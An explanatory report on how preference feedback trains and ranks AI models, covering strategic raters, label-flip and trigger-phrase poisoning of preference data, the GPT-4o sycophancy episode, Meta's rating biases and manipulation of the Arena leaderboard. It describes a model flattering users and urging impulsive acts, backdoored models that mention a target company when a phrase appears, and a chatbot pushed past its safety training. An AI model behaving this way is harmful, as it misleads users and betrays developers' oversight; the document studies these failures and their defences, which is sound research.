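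A system can protect the worst-off group without recognising each user, but the other group can lose far more than the worst-off group gains. Compared with always giving B, the protective mix in the table raises the majority's satisfaction by 0.04 and cuts the minority's by 0.36. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a more flexible version that maximises average satisfaction while keeping everyone above a chosen floor. On the Community Alignment data, this version removed the harms below the floor but lowered average satisfaction, and the reduction grew as the floor was raised. Most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people. The researchers calculated these results from preferences fitted to past choices, without training a language model to follow the rule.

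Siththaranjan and colleagues did test their own remedy on reward models built from language models. *Distributional preference learning* predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the WeBuildAI models. A wide range indicates that something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity, affects how people judge the answer. Another version estimates the probability of each of several evenly spaced scores, so the distribution can have any shape.

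The experiment used an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, but the models were trained without labels showing which was which. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores when the first version learned from helpfulness judgements alone, 77% for harmlessness alone, and 53% for the two combined. The lower combined figure showed that the method had detected the conflict between the two sets of judgements.

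The reward models then scored pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The cautious versions in the table score each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
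| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The gain came from deciding in advance that strong objections should count heavily, much as Tournesol does with its 20% quantile, and not from predicting a range. Without the cautious rule, the two versions that predicted a range preferred the harmful answer 30.5% and 32.1% of the time, more often than the standard model did. Giving objections this much weight is easy to defend when the objection is that an answer is dangerous, but harder when a small group simply dislikes an answer that most people want. This experiment didn't test disagreements of that second kind.

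## Dishonest and misleading feedback in AI training

Some raters have reasons to give dishonest feedback. Someone who wants a chatbot to favour one political party, for example, could choose answers that push it that way instead of the answers they find better. A reward model can serve people badly even when every rater is honest. Raters make mistakes, which put false comparisons into the data, and their sincere approval can teach a model the wrong thing.

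### Raters who exaggerate

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied raters who misreport their preferences to get a model they like better. The researchers assume that each rater's satisfaction with an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. One method they examine estimates each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons, adds up all the raters' estimated satisfaction and chooses the answer with the highest total.

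Raters can exaggerate their preferences even when they only choose between two answers. People with weak preferences choose less consistently, so a rater who picks the warmer answer every time appears to care strongly about warmth.

Suppose Dana cares only about warmth and Omar cares only about detail.

| | Warmth | Detail | Dana's satisfaction | Omar's satisfaction | Honest total | Total after Dana lies |
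|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If Dana and Omar are both honest, A wins. Dana would rather have B, so she pretends to dislike detail as much as she likes warmth. Her apparent satisfaction with A drops to 0, and B wins. The lie raises her actual satisfaction by 0.25 and lowers Omar's by 0.50.

Protecting the worst-off person doesn't prevent this. Suppose Omar cares equally about both features, so A gives each person a score of 0.50, while B gives Dana 0.75 and Omar 0.375. A rule that maximises the lower of the two scores chooses A. If Dana tells the same lie, she seems to get nothing from A, so the rule chooses B instead.

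One rater can do far more damage by lying about a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose ten raters value accuracy, and an eleventh wants answers that praise a certain football club. Answer A is accurate. Answer B is inaccurate, contains a faint hint of praise for the club and is full of emojis, which none of the raters care about. The eleventh rater can get B chosen by claiming to love emojis, whereas exaggerating a love of the club would fail because B contains so little praise. If each of the ten gives accuracy a weight of 0.1 and the largest possible weight is 1, the eleventh rater's false weight on emojis can equal the ten honest weights combined, and B wins if it has slightly more emojis than A has accuracy. Total satisfaction then falls from about 1 to almost 0, and the fainter the praise, the closer it gets to 0, so the chosen answer can be almost arbitrarily bad.

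The example depends on the honest raters having weak preferences. If they also used the maximum weight, accuracy would count for 10 and emojis for 1. Standard RLHF isn't safe either, because it pools everyone's comparisons in what is effectively a Borda count, which raters can also manipulate.

### The cost of removing the incentive to lie

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof method can, in the worst case, deliver only 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction, where k is the number of raters. Suppose each of 20 raters has a favourite answer that is worthless to everyone else, and they all share a second choice that they like almost as much. The shared choice gives a total of nearly 20, while any one rater's favourite gives about 1. But according to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to rules that use chance, a strategyproof method must follow a single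 rater, choose between two answers fixed in advance, or pick at random among such rules. When there are many possible answers, none of these reliably finds the shared choice.

The proposed remedy works under narrower conditions. It estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

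The crucial assumption is that the model can adjust each feature independently, for example by adding warmth without losing detail. Dana and Omar's two answers violate it, because the warmer one has no detail. When the assumption holds and the estimates are exact, the method amounts to a majority vote on whether answers should have more or less of each feature. Raters then gain nothing by exaggerating, because it doesn't change whether their vote is for more or less.

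With limited data, errors in the estimates can still let a rater gain by lying. The proven limit on this gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Each rater's comparisons must also cover everything the model might do, because a lie could push the model towards behaviour that the comparisons hardly covered.

Getting close to the highest possible total satisfaction takes even more data. One part of the proven upper limit on the shortfall shrinks as more raters join, but another grows in proportion to the number of raters. If that number doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold.

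The proof also assumes that the median weight is close to the average when there are many raters. That is true if opinions are spread symmetrically. But if 60% of raters slightly dislike a feature and 40% love it, the median reflects the 60%'s slight dislike, however many people take part. Developers therefore can't rely on this method to protect a minority with strong preferences.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a separate majority vote on each choice the model will face is strategyproof even if the features can't vary independently. However, they assume the system knows every rater's reported preferences exactly, which avoids the estimation errors that make the median method only approximately strategyproof.

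### How much false data it takes to change a model

Raters who exaggerate still want a model that suits them, but other people may want to sabotage it. Careless raters and software errors can also produce false labels by accident.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed randomly chosen preference labels in an Anthropic dataset and trained two small reward models on the result. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in a model with 86 million parameters. In a model with two billion, it took about 33%. Accuracy changed much less, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed, which a developer could easily overlook.

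Random labelling errors can shrink the measured gap between two answers without changing which one ranks higher. If raters prefer one answer to another 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry gap between them is 2.2. If random errors then reverse 20% of the labels, the measured preference falls to 74% and the gap to about 1.0.

Errors do more harm in close comparisons than in clear ones. When 30% of the labels were false, the signal nearly disappeared if the errors were in the comparisons with the smallest gaps, but mostly remained if they were in the clearest ones. Honest raters presumably make most of their mistakes on close comparisons, so real errors may do more harm than random ones.

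Raters may also fail to notice that a label is wrong. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the next page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it, and they noticed only 9% of the time. The page didn't show both answers together, which made the switch harder to spot. Still, asking raters to review their own labels probably wouldn't catch many errors. Wu also describes a scoring bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset that went unnoticed for months. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples.

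Deliberate corruption can work with much less false data. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of the comparisons used to train 22 open models, to try to make them mention a particular company or political subject when a prompt contained a certain phrase. Averaged over four such targets, the increase in mentions ranged from less than one percentage point for one model to 82 points for another. Without the phrase, most of the models behaved almost normally, so ordinary tests would probably miss the change. Larger models were more vulnerable in some model families and less vulnerable in others.

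*DPOison-VL* (2026) reports that corrupting 2% of the data was enough to redirect four models that handle images and text. The models in both studies are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about how much false data a leading model could tolerate.

These percentages are much lower than Wu's because random errors are diluted by many honest labels on similar answers. An attacker can concentrate corrupted labels on a rare situation with hardly any honest data, so their share of the whole dataset is a poor guide to their influence.

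### How well the defences work

Some training methods allow for wrong labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that direct preference optimisation got worse quickly as the share of reversed labels rose. Existing methods designed for noisy labels were moderately robust, and the paper's own method did best. It uses features such as answer length to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong.

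Methods designed to handle accidental labelling errors may do little against deliberate ones. Fu and colleagues tested one such method on a seven-billion-parameter model, and it reduced the average effect of the corrupted data by only about 5%. A training method that was not designed for noisy labels reduced it by about 25%.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) instead remove the comparisons that could do the most damage if their labels were false. In the simple models their theory covers, reversing a label affects training more when the two answers have very different features, whichever answer won. Developers can therefore calculate the potential damage without knowing which labels are false.

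They tested the method by reversing 30% of the labels in a set of 160,000 comparisons and measuring how differently the trained model behaved from a model trained on clean data. The method reduced this difference by 88% when the false labels were on the comparisons it removes. In a second test, the false labels were chosen to push the model towards a particular behaviour. Here the method reduced the difference by only 9% beyond what an ordinary penalty for moving away from the starting model achieved.

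The method discards as many comparisons as the developer thinks might be false, and many of these may be honest. When fewer labels are false, losing good data could do more harm than the false labels would have. If the developer underestimates the number of false labels, the theoretical guarantee no longer applies.

Developers can also try to correct labels instead of discarding them. In two public datasets, *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 20–25% of labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions. Language models trained on the corrected data improved more than those trained on the original labels, which suggests that public datasets contain many errors even without an attack. But the same procedure could erase a minority's honest preferences, and a model trained on corrupted data may classify the false labels as correct.

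### When ChatGPT began to flatter its users

Companies also collect feedback from ordinary users, for example through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and the chatbot started to flatter people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

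The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company thought user ratings had probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers. It didn't estimate how much of the problem the ratings alone had caused.

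The update mostly did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the testers didn't explicitly flag flattery, partly because some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no release test that measured flattery. The company released the update because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called wrong.

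The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward, so a flattering model would do well on both if people like being flattered.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then started adding tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to give expert testers more weight and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials looked good.

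OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when users later discover that they received bad advice, but some never will.

Feedback can mislead training even when nobody lies or runs fake accounts. A person who enjoys hearing that their weak business plan is brilliant may sincerely give the response a thumbs-up. Medians and trust scores can't fix this, because the approval is genuine and many people share it.

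### What a thumbs-up measures

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble with the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often left useful clarifying questions unrated and gave a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so a model trained to predict these ratings scored long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common, so the ratings rewarded flattery. The balance of positive and negative ratings also differed between activities such as romantic role-play and making images, so the model could predict ratings from the activity alone, regardless of the answer's quality.

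When Meta tested one version of its chatbot, a reward model trained on user conversations gave the new chatbot's answers the higher score more than 70% of the time, but engagement fell in a live trial. Meta concluded that predicted user ratings were unsuitable as a direct reward. It now uses them only to help select answers for training examples, and its main reward comes from the judgements of trained annotators. This gives Meta more control over quality, but the annotators also judge how engaging an answer is, and an engaging answer isn't necessarily good for the user.

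Users may approve of an answer because it is harmful. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real case in which someone responded positively after getting a chatbot to bypass its safety training. Users can also give dishonest feedback. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues simulated training and found that one ordinary user's votes could make a seven-billion-parameter model assert false claims.

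Ignoring user feedback would also be a mistake. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared answers that models revised with and without user feedback. The models fixed the original problem much more often with the feedback. When a fix was possible only because of the feedback, AI judges often failed to recognise it and preferred the worse answer. Tests that rely on AI judges may therefore underestimate the value of user feedback.

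### Which protections carry over from content scoring

Tournesol can limit how far one person moves a video's score because every video has its own score. A language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so feedback on one subject can affect answers about another, which makes one person's effect much harder to limit. It is easier to limit each person's share of the data. If no account can supply more than 0.1% of the comparisons, corrupting 3% takes at least 30 accounts. This limit requires a record of who made each comparison, which PRISM and Community Alignment both include.

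Meta instead limits each AI character to 3% of the conversations it selects for training. This prevents a few popular characters from dominating the data, but it doesn't limit how much one user can contribute, because a user can talk to many characters.

A cap on each account is useful only if people can't easily open more accounts. A company can check annotators' identities when it hires them, but a chatbot open to the public faces the same trade in cheap accounts as X does.

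Sampling methods used in content scoring can also be applied to AI training. OpenAI tries new models on a small number of users before release, and Meta tests them on randomly chosen groups. Random selection makes it harder for an organised group to dominate a trial, but it doesn't correct a preference that most users share. Companies could also compare volunteered ratings with ratings requested from a random sample, as X does. Requesting ratings at random points in a conversation would reduce the bias towards endings that Meta found.

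Another option is to have several people judge the same answers. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a set of real conversations. When they tested a reward model against one randomly chosen annotator's labels, its accuracy was 59% before training and 59–60% after. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to 71%, so noisy labels had hidden the improvement. Training on single labels worked about as well as training only on unanimous ones. For subjective judgements like these, a company with a limited budget may therefore do better to save repeated labels for testing. But testing only on unanimous pairs leaves out the questions on which people disagree, so the company would need to test those separately.

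## Ranking AI models by public vote

Comparisons of AI answers can rank finished models as well as train new ones. The best-known public ranking is Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. It later became LMArena and then Arena, a company that sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks.

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, and two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, and people may vote as often as they like.

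Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The scores use the Elo scale from chess, on which a model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win about 64% of votes between them. Arena's current rules, published in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require at least 1,000 votes before a model appears in the ranking, and models usually get more. With 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the margin of error is about 22 points in either direction, so a difference of a few places can easily be due to chance.

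Arena gets tens of millions of visits a month, according to the Chinese news site DoNews in *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026). In October 2026, it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by the investment firms Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Its paid evaluations were bringing in $100 million a year by June, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Arena presents itself as a neutral third party, but it has a financial reason to keep developers happy. That makes outside checks more important, although it doesn't show that payments affect the ranking. Arena makes such checks easier by publishing its ranking code and part of its data.

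The ranking can go wrong in three ways. People can cast false votes, honest voters can reward the wrong quality, and companies can choose which of their models to enter.

### False votes

Hiding the models' names is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite regardless of its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that this protection is weak. For most models they tested, a simple classifier based on word counts could recognise the model's answers to suitable prompts with over 95% accuracy.

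Researchers built a simulated leaderboard from 1.7 million real votes and added false votes to it. The simulated attacker voted only when the target model seemed to be one of the two models being compared.

| Change in the target's rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

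The attacker needs about 65 prompts for each vote because the target model rarely appears. Arena can look for this pattern of many prompts and few votes.

Without any defences, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the classifier. Arena already had bot detection and usage limits, so this figure did not reflect the actual cost. Requiring a login makes each account more expensive, and limiting prompts per account means the attacker needs more accounts. But accounts can still be cheap. If each one could submit 50 prompts, moving a model from second to first would take 900 accounts, or about $230 at the average price of an American phone verification in Cambridge's index.

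Rejecting prompts that someone has used before would be more effective. The attacker would have to train a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 per classifier, so the same attack would cost about $99,000. However, this wouldn't stop a developer from promoting its own model, because it has easier ways to recognise that model's answers.

The researchers also tested a check that compares each account's votes with normal voting patterns. It caught attackers who voted at random when their target was absent, but not those who voted in line with the public ranking. Arena could catch those attackers by publishing slightly inaccurate scores and looking for accounts whose votes copy the errors. Larger errors make the attackers easier to catch but also put the public ranking in the wrong order.

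Huang, Nasr and colleagues told Arena about the problem in August 2024. When they published, Arena was adding logins and CAPTCHAs, and it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

### How few votes can decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many votes someone would have to remove to change which model ranked first. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to confirm the result.

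Removing two votes from a public set of 57,477 Arena votes made the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, swap places. Removing three changed which models were in the top five. In both votes that decided first place, one of the GPT-4 models had lost to an opponent ranked 43rd or lower. Such upsets have extra influence in a Bradley-Terry fit. If a model with an 80% chance of winning loses, the loss pulls its score down 1.6 times as hard as a loss to an equally rated model.

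Two votes can change the order only if the scores are practically equal, in which case it is a mistake to treat the model in first place as better than the one in second. Arena also publishes rankings based on margins of error, which should help, though Huang, Shen and colleagues found cases where a model lost its sole lead in these rankings too after a small share of the votes was removed.

MT-bench, an older test in which experts judged answers to 80 prepared questions, was much more stable. Changing its top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that expert judges and better questions explain this. But MT-bench compared only six models, so its leaders may have been further apart. Basketball results also support this explanation, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team, even though game results don't depend on voters.

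### Honest votes for the wrong quality

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, introduced a correction called *style control*. It adds the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

log odds(A over B) = s(A) − s(B) + b × (A's style − B's style)

Here s is a model's score and b measures how much voters reward a feature of style. The first version had a separate b for each of four features: length, headers, bold text and lists. The regression estimates the b values and the scores together. It can separate style from the rest of a model's appeal because differences in style, such as length, vary from one pair of answers to the next.

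Suppose two models are equally good, but one of them, A, writes longer answers and wins 56% of the votes. The ordinary method gives A a lead of about 42 points. If the length coefficient b is 0.24 and A's answers are one unit longer on the regression's scale, style control attributes the whole lead to length and gives both models the same score.

The correction changed the order noticeably. Arena reported that OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini fell and Anthropic's Claude models rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added corrections for emojis and a positive tone. Of the two features whose estimates are easiest to compare, length had a far larger effect (0.24) than headers (0.03). With all the corrections, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

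Style control can also remove credit that a model deserves. A longer answer may be better because it includes a necessary warning, and Arena acknowledges that a positive tone may accompany real quality. The correction also adjusts only for features that have been measured, so a model still gets full credit for votes won by a confident false answer of ordinary length, or by flattery that the tone measure doesn't detect.

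Another approach is to measure faults that voters tend to overlook. Arena launched an Alignment Index on 8 October 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. DoNews reports that the index ranks models by how often they do things nobody asked for, attribute facts to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task.

### Choosing which models to enter

In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick entered the ranking near the top. Meta had released a different version for download. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

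Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. They combined several sources covering two million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. By collecting comparisons from Arena, they found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google had tested ten, and academic labs none. A developer could release the variant with the best private score and leave the other scores unpublished.

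Choosing the highest-scoring variant inflates its score, even if all the variants are identical. With 1,000 votes each, their scores are typically about 11 points too high or too low, and the highest of 27 scores will on average be about 22 points too high. New votes reduce this error because they didn't influence the choice. If Arena adds 3,000 new votes to the original 1,000, about a quarter of the error remains, or five to six points.

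Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Arena replied that the identical models' margins of error overlapped. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose between two scores benefits from chance differences like these.

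Arena had a better case against the paper's simulation, which suggested that private testing could add 50 points or more. That gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to any developer. Singh and several other researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the rankings, so both sides have an interest in the dispute.

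Arena's estimate covers only advantages due to luck. If Arena's voters really prefer one variant, its advantage will remain however many new votes are cast. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model. Willison objected that Arena's first response had skipped the main problem: letting companies hide their other scores encourages them to game the ranking.

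Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and Arena has adopted some of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private variant | Only the developer sees private scores |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances for public models, with exceptions |
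| List all retired models | Adopted |

Retiring a model affects the ranking because prompts change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, so a retired model's score may reflect questions that people now ask less often. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation of four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the others.

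The exceptions in the fourth row allow some models to appear more often than others. An earlier LMArena policy gave the ten highest-scoring models extra appearances, and the April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still mentioned showing new and leading models more often. The current version omits that example but allows adjustments for "overall user experience". Arena reweights the votes so that unequal exposure doesn't bias the scores, but models that appear more often still get smaller margins of error.

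Arena has also made changes that the researchers didn't list. If a developer tested a model privately, the model's score stays marked as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. When Arena publishes a score before a model's official release, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. These rules address lucky scores in private testing and the kind of confusion that Meta caused, but a company can still test many variants and publish only the one that scores best.

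The three faults need different remedies, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

| Remedy | False votes | Wrong quality | Selective entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins, limits and checks on voting patterns | Make attacks more expensive | No effect | No effect |
| Style control | Little effect | Removes the influence of measured features | Helps only if variants differ in those features |
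| New votes after release | Little effect, since attackers can vote again | No effect | Remove luck, but not tuning to voters' tastes |
| Publishing every private score | No effect | No effect | Shows how many attempts a company made |

### When developers train for the ranking

A developer who tests 27 variants by public vote and releases the favourite is already using the votes as a training signal. The developer uses them much as it would use a reward model, but to choose among whole models instead of single answers. It can then build new variants from the winner and test those.

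Developers can also train on the conversations. A company that runs a model receives every prompt Arena sends to it, and Arena shares conversation data with developers when it tests their unreleased models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19% of the data and OpenAI 20%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 30%. An earlier figure of about 9% for open models covered only fully open-source ones, and Arena objected that it left out models such as Llama. Adding the 30% gives 39%, close to Arena's own figure of 41%, so the two sides mostly disagreed about which models to call open.

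Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training data from Arena, to find out how much that data helps. They used an AI judge to compare the copies with a similar Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Correct on MMLU |
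|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena replied that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge isn't the same as live voting. We therefore can't use the experiment to work out how many places a model would gain, but ArenaHard's results normally follow the public ranking closely. Live prompts are also partly repetitive, since 7% of those Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

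Some of the improvement may be real, because a model trained on people's actual questions could answer them better. But a model trained for votes also learns whatever else wins them, as happened when OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings. Style control reduces the reward for long answers and lists, so developers have a reason to look for appealing features that it doesn't yet measure. In this experiment, the share of wins on ArenaHard more than doubled while general knowledge didn't improve. Buyers should therefore check whether a model that has risen in the ranking has also improved on tests that don't depend on approval.
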